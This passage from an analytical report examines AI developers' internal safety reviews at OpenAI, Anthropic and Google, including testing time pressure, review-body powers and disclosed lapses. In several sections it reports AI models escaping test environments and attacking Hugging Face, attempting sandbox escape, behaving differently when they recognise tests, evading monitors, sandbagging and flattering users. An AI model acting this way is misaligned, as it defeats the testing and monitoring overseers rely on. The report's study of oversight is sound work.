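Comparing different organisations is easier but has the same weakness. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, ranging from the oversight of sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost argued that disclosure stops being an adequate remedy as AI becomes more capable relative to its overseers. But the voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable systems and have the weakest institutional design of the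 six. Rost acknowledges that the sample is not enough to separate the effect of capability from that of institutional design, and one analyst made all the ratings.

Records of overrides would be a more direct measure. Each override means that the first three steps succeeded and the last one failed, so dividing overrides by objections estimates how often objections fail. A record with no overrides is harder to interpret, because the chief executive may respect the reviewers, or the reviewers may object only when they expect to win.

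Records of the conditions that reviewers impose would help too. Dated copies of both Kestrel proposals, at 70% and 92%, would be good evidence that the review changed the release. A developer could fake this evidence by having engineers submit a weak first version, but that would waste a lot of their time.

The first step, finding problems, is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the problems that staff miss. A developer could estimate the share of problems its staff find by planting known faults in some test submissions and counting how many they catch.

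### Scores from outside

Studies of AI companies have mostly scored documents and practices, and the main ones report neither of the two rates. The closest to a compliance study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies from 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had done what it promised.

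Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

A company that did the work but published nothing about it would score zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a promise was broken. This matters most for the security of model weights, where companies have good reasons to stay silent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could also get a point without keeping its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents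 the detection of abuse material.

One of the 30 indicators, whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, deals directly with internal control. To pass, a company must name such a team and give it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made the teams' assessments part of the process before a launch and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite having the highest total score, while Inflection scored only 36.7% overall. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how much power a company's safety staff have.

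The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Comparing developers with strong and weak review bodies would have the same problem, since careful companies are more likely to set up strong review bodies.

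The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent practice. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute's summary lists governance and accountability grades of B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind and D+ for Meta.

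Some of the index's criticisms concern the powers executives hold over releases. It advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. Its letter grades do not measure how often executives have used these powers.

The index does capture a failing that the two rates would miss, which is the lack of a full published safety framework. It recommends that Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each publish one. A study of compliance alone would find no violations at a company with no stated targets. It would also miss much of the retreat described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), since a company can fully comply with a target it has weakened.

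The index covers evidence up to a few weeks before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Researchers could now check whether companies with better governance grades go on to have fewer serious lapses. The test would be weak because there are only nine companies, and companies that disclose more would appear to have more lapses.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

Anthropic has published more than most about where it fell short. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reviewed its own compliance and listed four lapses. One was the round of testing that finished three days late. The others also concerned testing:

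- Anthropic had replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy. It considered the new tests better, and the old wording ambiguous about whether an update was necessary.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic wrote that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

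Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. None is a known case of releasing a model that missed a target, but three affect whether anyone would have noticed such a release. Tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities understate its danger, and a model that wrongly appears to be below a threshold is never held to the stricter target. This failure happens at the first step in the chain, so reviewers see nothing to object to.

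A more serious lapse became public in 2026. In May 2025, according to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewers saw the traffic.

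Anthropic later had a model search the human side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. A study of launches alone would have recorded May 2025 as a release with its safeguards in place.

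The gap also affected Anthropic's own risk assessment. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms, and in August it corrected that rating to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". A review body that relied on the February rating could have followed its procedure exactly and still been wrong about the facts. A compliance study would therefore need to record both what the reviewers knew at the time and what the company learned later.

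Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so readers should be able to track such corrections over time. Counting lapses would still be a bad way to compare companies, because the count also depends on how hard each company looks for lapses and whether it publishes them.

Anthropic's own list is incomplete too. The company gave an instance of Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the August report for omissions. The Next Web reports that Claude objected to the complete redaction of one incident, which it described as among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted.

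## What reviewers are told and how much time they have

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group learns about a model mainly from the capability and safeguards reports that other staff write, so it depends on those writers' judgment of what is worth mentioning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version of its rules, the writers also recommended to the group what the company should change. It makes sense for specialists to write the reports, because the group's members are company leaders with other jobs, and a round of testing can produce more transcripts than they could read.

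### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the reviewers of Kestrel, the invented model, read that it succeeds in 72% of simulated break-ins and refuses 92% of disguised hacking requests. Both figures are accurate. However, the team ran only 50 break-ins, of which Kestrel managed 36. Even if those 50 were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% confidence interval would be about

$$0.72 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50}} \approx 0.72 \pm 0.12,$$

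or 60% to 84%. A reviewer who saw only "72%" would think the team knew much more about Kestrel than it did.

A different problem with the refusal rate is that it can hide failures on the most dangerous requests. The team sent Kestrel 1,000 requests. Kestrel refused 870 of the 900 about ordinary office networks, but only 50 of the 100 about power stations, which were the most dangerous. Its overall refusal rate was still 92%.

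Summaries also tend to leave out disagreement. Two of Kestrel's five testers might suspect that several break-ins failed because of a broken tool rather than a lack of skill. If the other three disagree, the report will probably give the majority's figure. A reviewer who knew about the dispute could ask the team to fix the tool and retry those break-ins, which might take an afternoon.

More gets lost as the information moves up the company. Suppose people condense the evidence four times, as it passes from the testers to the report, then to the group's recommendation, the chief executive's briefing, and finally the board committee. If a serious caveat has an 80% chance of being kept each time, the committee would hear of it with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, even though nobody lied or hid anything.

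Reviewers may never get a full report on some dangers, because OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if, among other conditions, it can build or adopt tests for it. Abilities that don't meet all the conditions may go into a second group, the Research Categories, which includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards. The advisory group receives periodic reviews of these abilities, but they have no capability thresholds. This is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can measure is hard to enforce, but it means that reviewers get the most systematic evidence about the dangers that are easiest to test.

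The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version because it says little about which tests the company will run or how much assurance it needs. A reviewer who thinks the evidence is insufficient therefore has no written minimum to cite.

### Testing against a launch date

Suppose Kestrel's developer has announced a launch on 1 June and planned three weeks of testing before it. The engineers finish nine days late, but the launch date doesn't change, so the testers have 12 days. The automated tests take three days and go ahead as planned. Experts need two weeks to attack the safeguards by hand, so they stop early. A six-week laboratory study would not have fit even in the original three weeks.

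On 30 May the reviewers receive whatever is finished. They should be asking whether the developer has done enough to know that Kestrel meets its targets, but in two days they can only determine whether any finished test went badly. An unfinished test produces no bad results, so it can easily be mistaken for a pass. If the experts did find a flaw on day ten, the team would have time to add a filter but not to retrain the model.

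Reviewers could ask for more time to test, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. So the executives who set the launch date can also refuse the extra testing.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch that May. The tests took about a week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

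Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned the week GPT-4o launched. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint about the company's priorities. His complaint covered a period of years, so it supports the general claim of pressure but isn't evidence about that week of tests.

No one has shown that GPT-4o missed a safety target. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models still could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that was right, a rushed review in 2024 did little harm. But OpenAI based this conclusion on its own evaluations, and rushed evaluations are more likely to miss risks.

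Testing times seem to have fallen further over the following year. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to greater efficiency, including automated tests.

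Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the drop, since a computer can run a thousand simulated break-ins overnight. But it doesn't speed up laboratory experiments or give a human attacker two months to learn how a model behaves.

OpenAI spent longer on at least one question about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber abilities. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. It began releasing the model two days later. The 25 days from the announcement to the conclusion cover one category of risk in one model, while the 2025 figures are testers' accounts of the time they had overall, so the two can't be compared directly. It is unclear whether a typical model now gets more testing than one did in 2025.

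### The warnings about monitoring

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*). The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

In the long account printed by the Indian newspaper DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly.

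The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warnings existed. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. "Ignored" may be slightly too strong, since the executives did answer and gave the release schedule as a reason for pressing on.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the paper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the remarks the paper printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the email exchange.

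Hindsight may make the executives look worse than they were. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and reporters look for the ones that came true. If the executives had received two hundred warnings that year and five had been well founded, it would be harder to blame them for misjudging this one. Still, adding monitoring to a test usually costs much less than cancelling a release, so acting on such a warning can be worthwhile even if it is probably wrong.

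Frenkel and colleagues do not report whether the emails reached the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. If they did not, word of the problem stopped at the second step of the chain, between the people who found it and the people appointed to review it. Otherwise, the failure came later, and better information would not have helped.

A company can have a reporting channel that works badly. The security researcher Patrick Wardle told the Times that his group had reported a flaw that exposed users' private chat logs, and that the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such bugs. It reached the right engineers only when he contacted the company's chief information security officer and friends who worked there. This was an ordinary software bug reported from outside, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles test results. But an employee who reports a worrying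 test result and has no influential friends could face the same delay.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its AI agents had escaped their test environment. The company needed better monitoring if it missed the signs, or someone with a reason to pass them on if it ignored them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

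No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Pusateri's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed out that the company had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

### What David Robinson saw, and what he concluded

David Robinson, who published his criticism in The Atlantic in October 2026, helped to produce the written evidence. According to The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

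His job gave him direct knowledge of how the company put its safety reports together and how that work changed over many launches. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him calling the work, in which he took part, a series of "perpetual sprints". His experience makes him a better witness to time pressure than most of OpenAI's critics. But the press accounts of his essay give no testing times and mention no finding that staff dropped from a report, so they don't show how many problems were missed because of the pace.

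Robinson thinks the cause is that OpenAI's leaders succeeded through extreme confidence and approach safety with what Mint quotes as "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. The company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this guarantees periodic failures, and that such failures will be unacceptable once models become capable enough.

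Iterative deployment has some merit because real users find problems that no laboratory test would. It works as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. Robinson and OpenAI seem to disagree mainly about how long failures will stay that small.

His experience is weaker evidence for this diagnosis than for the pace of work, because competition could make staff rush even if they were pessimistic. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Two more weeks of testing will help if staff are rushing to meet a launch date, but if they're convinced that the model is fine, they may spend that time confirming it. Robinson thinks people should look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where layers of safeguards stop one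 person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wants new science to establish that more capable models will act safely when nobody is watching.

OpenAI told Mint that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. In its reply, OpenAI didn't address whether the people who wrote those 12 reports had enough time. Robinson left after the company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left, and soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called policy violations involving sensitive information.

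### What the tests can miss

Unhurried testers can write a full and honest report and still be wrong about the model. Some of the behaviour that reviewers care about is rare. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its isolated test environment in 1.5% of test runs, as Asianet Newsable reports. If a tester does ten runs with a model like this, the chance of seeing no escape attempt at all is

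$$0.985^{10} \approx 0.86.$$

If a model attempts an action in about 1.5% of runs, it takes about 200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. If customers ran the model a million times under similar conditions, it would make about 15,000 attempts. A short round of testing can therefore miss a behaviour that will occur many times after release.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose Kestrel tries to get around its monitoring in a share $r$ of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $q$ of the tests, the testers will see attempts in only

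$$r_{\text{seen}} = (1-q)\,r$$

of their runs. An observed rate of 1% could mean that the true rate is 1%, if Kestrel never recognises a test, or 10%, if it recognises nine tests in ten. More runs would make the 1% figure more precise but would not help to distinguish these cases.

Testers can try to estimate $q$ by searching the model's step-by-step reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. This gives a lower bound at best, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can also build more realistic tests, which takes time.

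Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how the two problems combine. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, had early access to the model. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. A summary that said only "Apollo found no serious problems" would have been badly misleading, although true, because it would have left out how little Apollo could conclude.

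Monitoring gives reviewers another source of evidence and can continue after release, but it has similar limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A clean monitoring record is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for a model that cannot evade the monitors, although the result doesn't mean that Astra would evade them uninstructed.

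OpenAI's rule for sandbagging helps only if someone notices that the model is holding back. If nobody does, the reviewers get a low score and have no reason to distrust it.

### Working conditions for reviewers

A minimum testing time would deal most directly with the problem of launch dates. The period should start when the engineers stop changing the model, and restart if they make a change that could affect the results. If the engineers finish nine days late, the launch then moves back nine days. The evidence doesn't support any particular number of days, so it would be better to set the minimum by the slowest test the release depends on. A small update might need three days, and a model near a new biological threshold might need two months.

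One objection to longer testing is that delay hurts the developer and people who would benefit from the model. Another is that testing can itself be dangerous. Testers often switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Extra weeks of badly monitored testing would add to that danger, so a developer would need to fix the problem raised in the two employees' emails before lengthening its tests.

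Reviewers should also be able to see the raw results, though they don't need to read all of them. If 5% of Kestrel's transcripts show a problem that the summary leaves out, a reviewer who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Reading a sample would catch many omissions, and report writers would be more careful if they expected someone to check. It would not reveal abilities that the tests failed to draw out.

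OpenAI has already agreed to give outsiders this sort of access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its embedded assessors can receive evaluation data and copies of models from different stages of training, use monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. It would be odd to give the company's own reviewers less. Wider access makes leaks more likely, especially of transcripts about weapons, so a developer might let reviewers read the most sensitive transcripts only on a secure machine.

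A rule on dissent would preserve disagreements that summaries tend to soften or omit. Testers who disagree with a report could attach a written objection that nobody else may edit, and the review body would have to answer it in writing. In Kestrel's case, two sentences about a broken tool would be enough. However, written objections can later embarrass the company in court. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and a cautious lawyer might advise staff to raise their doubts in conversation instead. Asking every tester to write either "I agree" or "I disagree because" would make it harder to stay silent, although some would still sign to avoid trouble.

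Finally, staff need a way to reach the board without going through management, because directors who hear about safety only from executives are unlikely to hear about the executives' own lapses. OpenAI's board had trouble getting information in 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an account in The Atlantic in which the directors discovered that Sam Altman "had not been forthcoming with them" on several issues, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, an earlier body that reviewed releases. This is a second-hand account of a bitter dispute.

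The two employees who warned about monitoring emailed executives who were trying to keep to a release schedule. If the employees had been able to write directly to the board's safety committee, someone not responsible for the launch could have judged the same warnings. OpenAI already allows any employee to report a suspected breach of its framework, but poor monitoring during a test might not breach any written rule. Staff would therefore have to be allowed to write to the committee about anything they think is dangerous, even if they cannot name a rule it breaks.

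## Whether reviewers can stop a release

Suppose reviewers are warned that Kestrel refuses only 84% of disguised hacking requests, below its 90% target, and they recommend against release. The chief executive wants to launch on Monday. Whether the reviewers can stop the launch depends mostly on what the chief executive would have to do to override them.

### Four kinds of stopping power

| What the review body can do | What the chief executive must do to release Kestrel anyway | What that costs the chief executive |
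|---|---|---|
| Advise | Receive the advice | Almost nothing |
| Require a written reply | Explain in writing why the objection is wrong or the risk acceptable | Some work, and a document that the board or a court may read later |
| Block unless a named person overrules it | Sign the override | Personal blame if the reviewers were right |
| Block outright | Fix the model, persuade the reviewers, or change the rules or the reviewers | The delay, or an open fight |

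OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do little more than advise, because the company's framework lets the chief executive reject a recommendation without replying to it. OpenAI's legal framework comes close to requiring a written reply, since the company must record why it finds a remaining risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's 2024–25 rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer could block a release by withholding approval.

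A rough calculation helps to compare these powers. Let $D$ be what a delay costs the company, $q$ the chance, in the chief executive's opinion, that the reviewers are right, $L$ the loss if they are, and $c$ the cost of the override itself. A chief executive who thinks only about these costs will go ahead if

$$D > qL + c.$$

Suppose a month's delay costs $40 million, and the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the reviewers are right, in which case releasing Kestrel would lose the company $300 million. If the reviewers can only advise, $c$ is close to zero and the expected loss is $30 million. That is less than the cost of delay, so the chief executive releases Kestrel on Monday. If the rules require a written reply to the reviewers, the loss might rise to $500 million, because a court could read in it that the company knew about the problem. The expected loss is then $50 million,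 which is more than the cost of delay, so the chief executive waits.

But a chief executive who gives the reviewers only a 2% chance of being right expects to lose $10 million, and releases Kestrel after sincerely explaining the decision in a memo. A duty to give reasons therefore restrains executives who already have doubts, but it does little to restrain confident ones, who would be stopped only if reviewers could block the release. David Robinson complained that OpenAI's leaders were too confident.

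Even if reviewers can block a release outright, the chief executive could get around them by loosening the target, declaring that the launch needs no review, or replacing the reviewers. These moves take longer and attract more attention than ignoring a memo.

### How OpenAI's committee got a veto

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an adviser to the full board. OpenAI reorganised it that September, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that its powers had grown from making recommendations to delaying launches. OpenAI's announcement did not make clear whether the committee could delay a launch without the rest of the board.

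The terms became much clearer in October 2025 because OpenAI needed something from two attorneys general. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so officials in both states supervise it. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, on conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. These bear on releases:

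- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those matters the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
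- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments.

The power to halt a model that is within its thresholds goes beyond enforcing stated targets. If the committee halted Kestrel when it met its target by refusing 92% of requests, a compliance study would record a hold on a compliant model, even if the committee had found a real danger that the target missed.

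The approval right could matter more. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a release that management has approved goes ahead unless the board intervenes. If the contract requires the committee to approve each release, no release can go ahead until it does. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether "effective" approval means the committee must consent first or only has a chance to object.

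Much of this authority may not have been new, and the committee may have had a veto for a year without the public knowing. California's memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already has, and refers to a written decision of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024. The chair, Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed existing authority (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

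The agreements gave people outside the company the power to enforce the committee's authority. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before making any material change to that authority, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she would sue if necessary. An attorney general who learns of a bad release after the launch can punish the company but can't prevent the release. The agreements are more likely to help by making executives who expect a lawsuit take the committee's objections more seriously.

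Critics doubted that the committee would use its power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" but that the commitments could turn out to be just "words on paper".

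### How the committee has used it

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

Kolter answered six months later, under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose organisers had criticised the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

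Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that an OpenAI review body can enforce an objection, and it partly answers Weissman. However, in the testimony quoted, he didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The models may have missed a stated target, or the committee may have wanted something the targets didn't cover. His testimony also helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's charge that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Two successes out of two is also a small sample, because if objections succeeded only half the time, both would still succeed one time in four.

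The requests for data from the board's committee may have mattered more than its formal requests. A director who asks for another test doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, only that the committee isn't ready to decide. Executives can also accept a request for a test more easily than a refusal. The Safety Advisory Group isn't allowed to filibuster, but the committee seems to have had some success with a milder form of delay, asking for more data.

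The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded changes to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain describes a sequence of events in which such a demand might have helped. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the suspicious activity or the crash.

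The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Lopatto and Field report that Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company whose releases the committee reviews. The committee's part-time directors would find it hard to contest management's technical claims without help of their own.

### Bard and the edited risk assessment

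Google's reviewers had much less power when the company launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. The New York Times reported the next month that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had concluded that Bard wasn't ready and recommended against releasing it. The team's director, Jen Gennai, then reportedly edited their risk assessment to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

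Gennai disputed this, telling the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. Google released Bard that month as an experiment with limited access.

Without both versions of the assessment, an outsider can't tell whether the edit made it more or less accurate, and a director is entitled to correct her team's mistakes. Either way, the edited assessment omitted the two reviewers' recommendation. If Gennai was right about the reviewers' role, they had no power even to advise on the launch.

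A veto for these two reviewers' team would not have helped them, because their director would have decided whether to use it. They needed a way to send their objection past the director under their own names. Bard was released over their objection, but it's unclear what stated target the release could have missed, because Google had only general AI principles in 2023 and no capability thresholds.

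### The board that dismissed a chief executive

OpenAI's board had far more formal authority than Google's reviewers when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the board's stated reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

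Witnesses in the Musk trial have since described the period first-hand. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the four directors, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence before the vote. Board members described Altman's resistance to their oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board.

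Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). For example, she said he had claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review. (A later section covers this kind of avoidance.) Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

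A senior executive shared the board's main complaint but didn't support its decision to dismiss Altman, because she thought it might destroy the company. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't run OpenAI without its staff.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is indirect evidence about whether a hold on a release would survive, because the board was deciding about a person rather than a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, also concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

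A hold should need much less backing. Employees whose model is six weeks late may be annoyed, but they don't have to choose between the board and their jobs. The reasons would also be easier to explain, because staff can check a claim such as "Kestrel refuses 84% and our published target is 90%", whereas they had to take a complaint about candour on trust from directors many of them hardly knew. Published targets can thus turn some formal authority into real authority. The advantage would disappear if a chief executive threatened to resign over a hold, because staff would then face the same choice as in 2023.

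### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's account of the review is unusually frank.

OpenAI checked each candidate with automated tests and with "vibe checks", in which its experts talk to a model at length to catch what the automated tests miss. It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

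OpenAI said it went ahead with the launch because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and admitted that this was "the wrong call" (quoted in FXStreet, 2025).

Later reporting makes the testers' warning sound more serious. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the winning version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. Four employees said in the investigation, printed in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that HH's users were more likely to come back every day.

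These accounts differ on whether the testers had only a vague unease or named the problem. In the first case, managers weighed a hunch against data from real users and guessed wrong. In the second, they overrode a correct and specific warning. In both cases, the testers could only advise, and the people who wanted to launch could cite a number to support them.

HH had scored well on OpenAI's safety evaluations, and the company had no target for sycophancy, so this release probably did not miss a stated target. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it could undo most of the mistake by going back to an earlier version, although The Decoder notes that the earlier version had problems with sycophancy too.

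OpenAI then changed its launch rules to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, as Franzen reported for VentureBeat. It also promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have been enough to stop HH. But someone must have the power to block a launch for the rule to work, and OpenAI did not say that the testers would have it.

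Some signs suggest that the change affected later launches. OpenAI had started to test for sycophancy by August 2025, when the GPT-5 system card reported a score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). No public record shows that OpenAI has blocked a launch over personality, or over testers' doubts that contradicted its measurements. The 2026 hold on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned whether the model stayed within its authorisation. Kolter's two requests might be examples, but nobody has said what they were about.

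### A veto or an executive decision with reasons

The argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive starts with accountability. When one person decides and signs a statement of the reasons, everybody knows whom to blame. If reviewers have a veto, the chief executive can point to their approval, and they can say they only applied the rules. Executives also hear about problems caused by delay that reviewers may not see or have to deal with, such as customers waiting for a fix.

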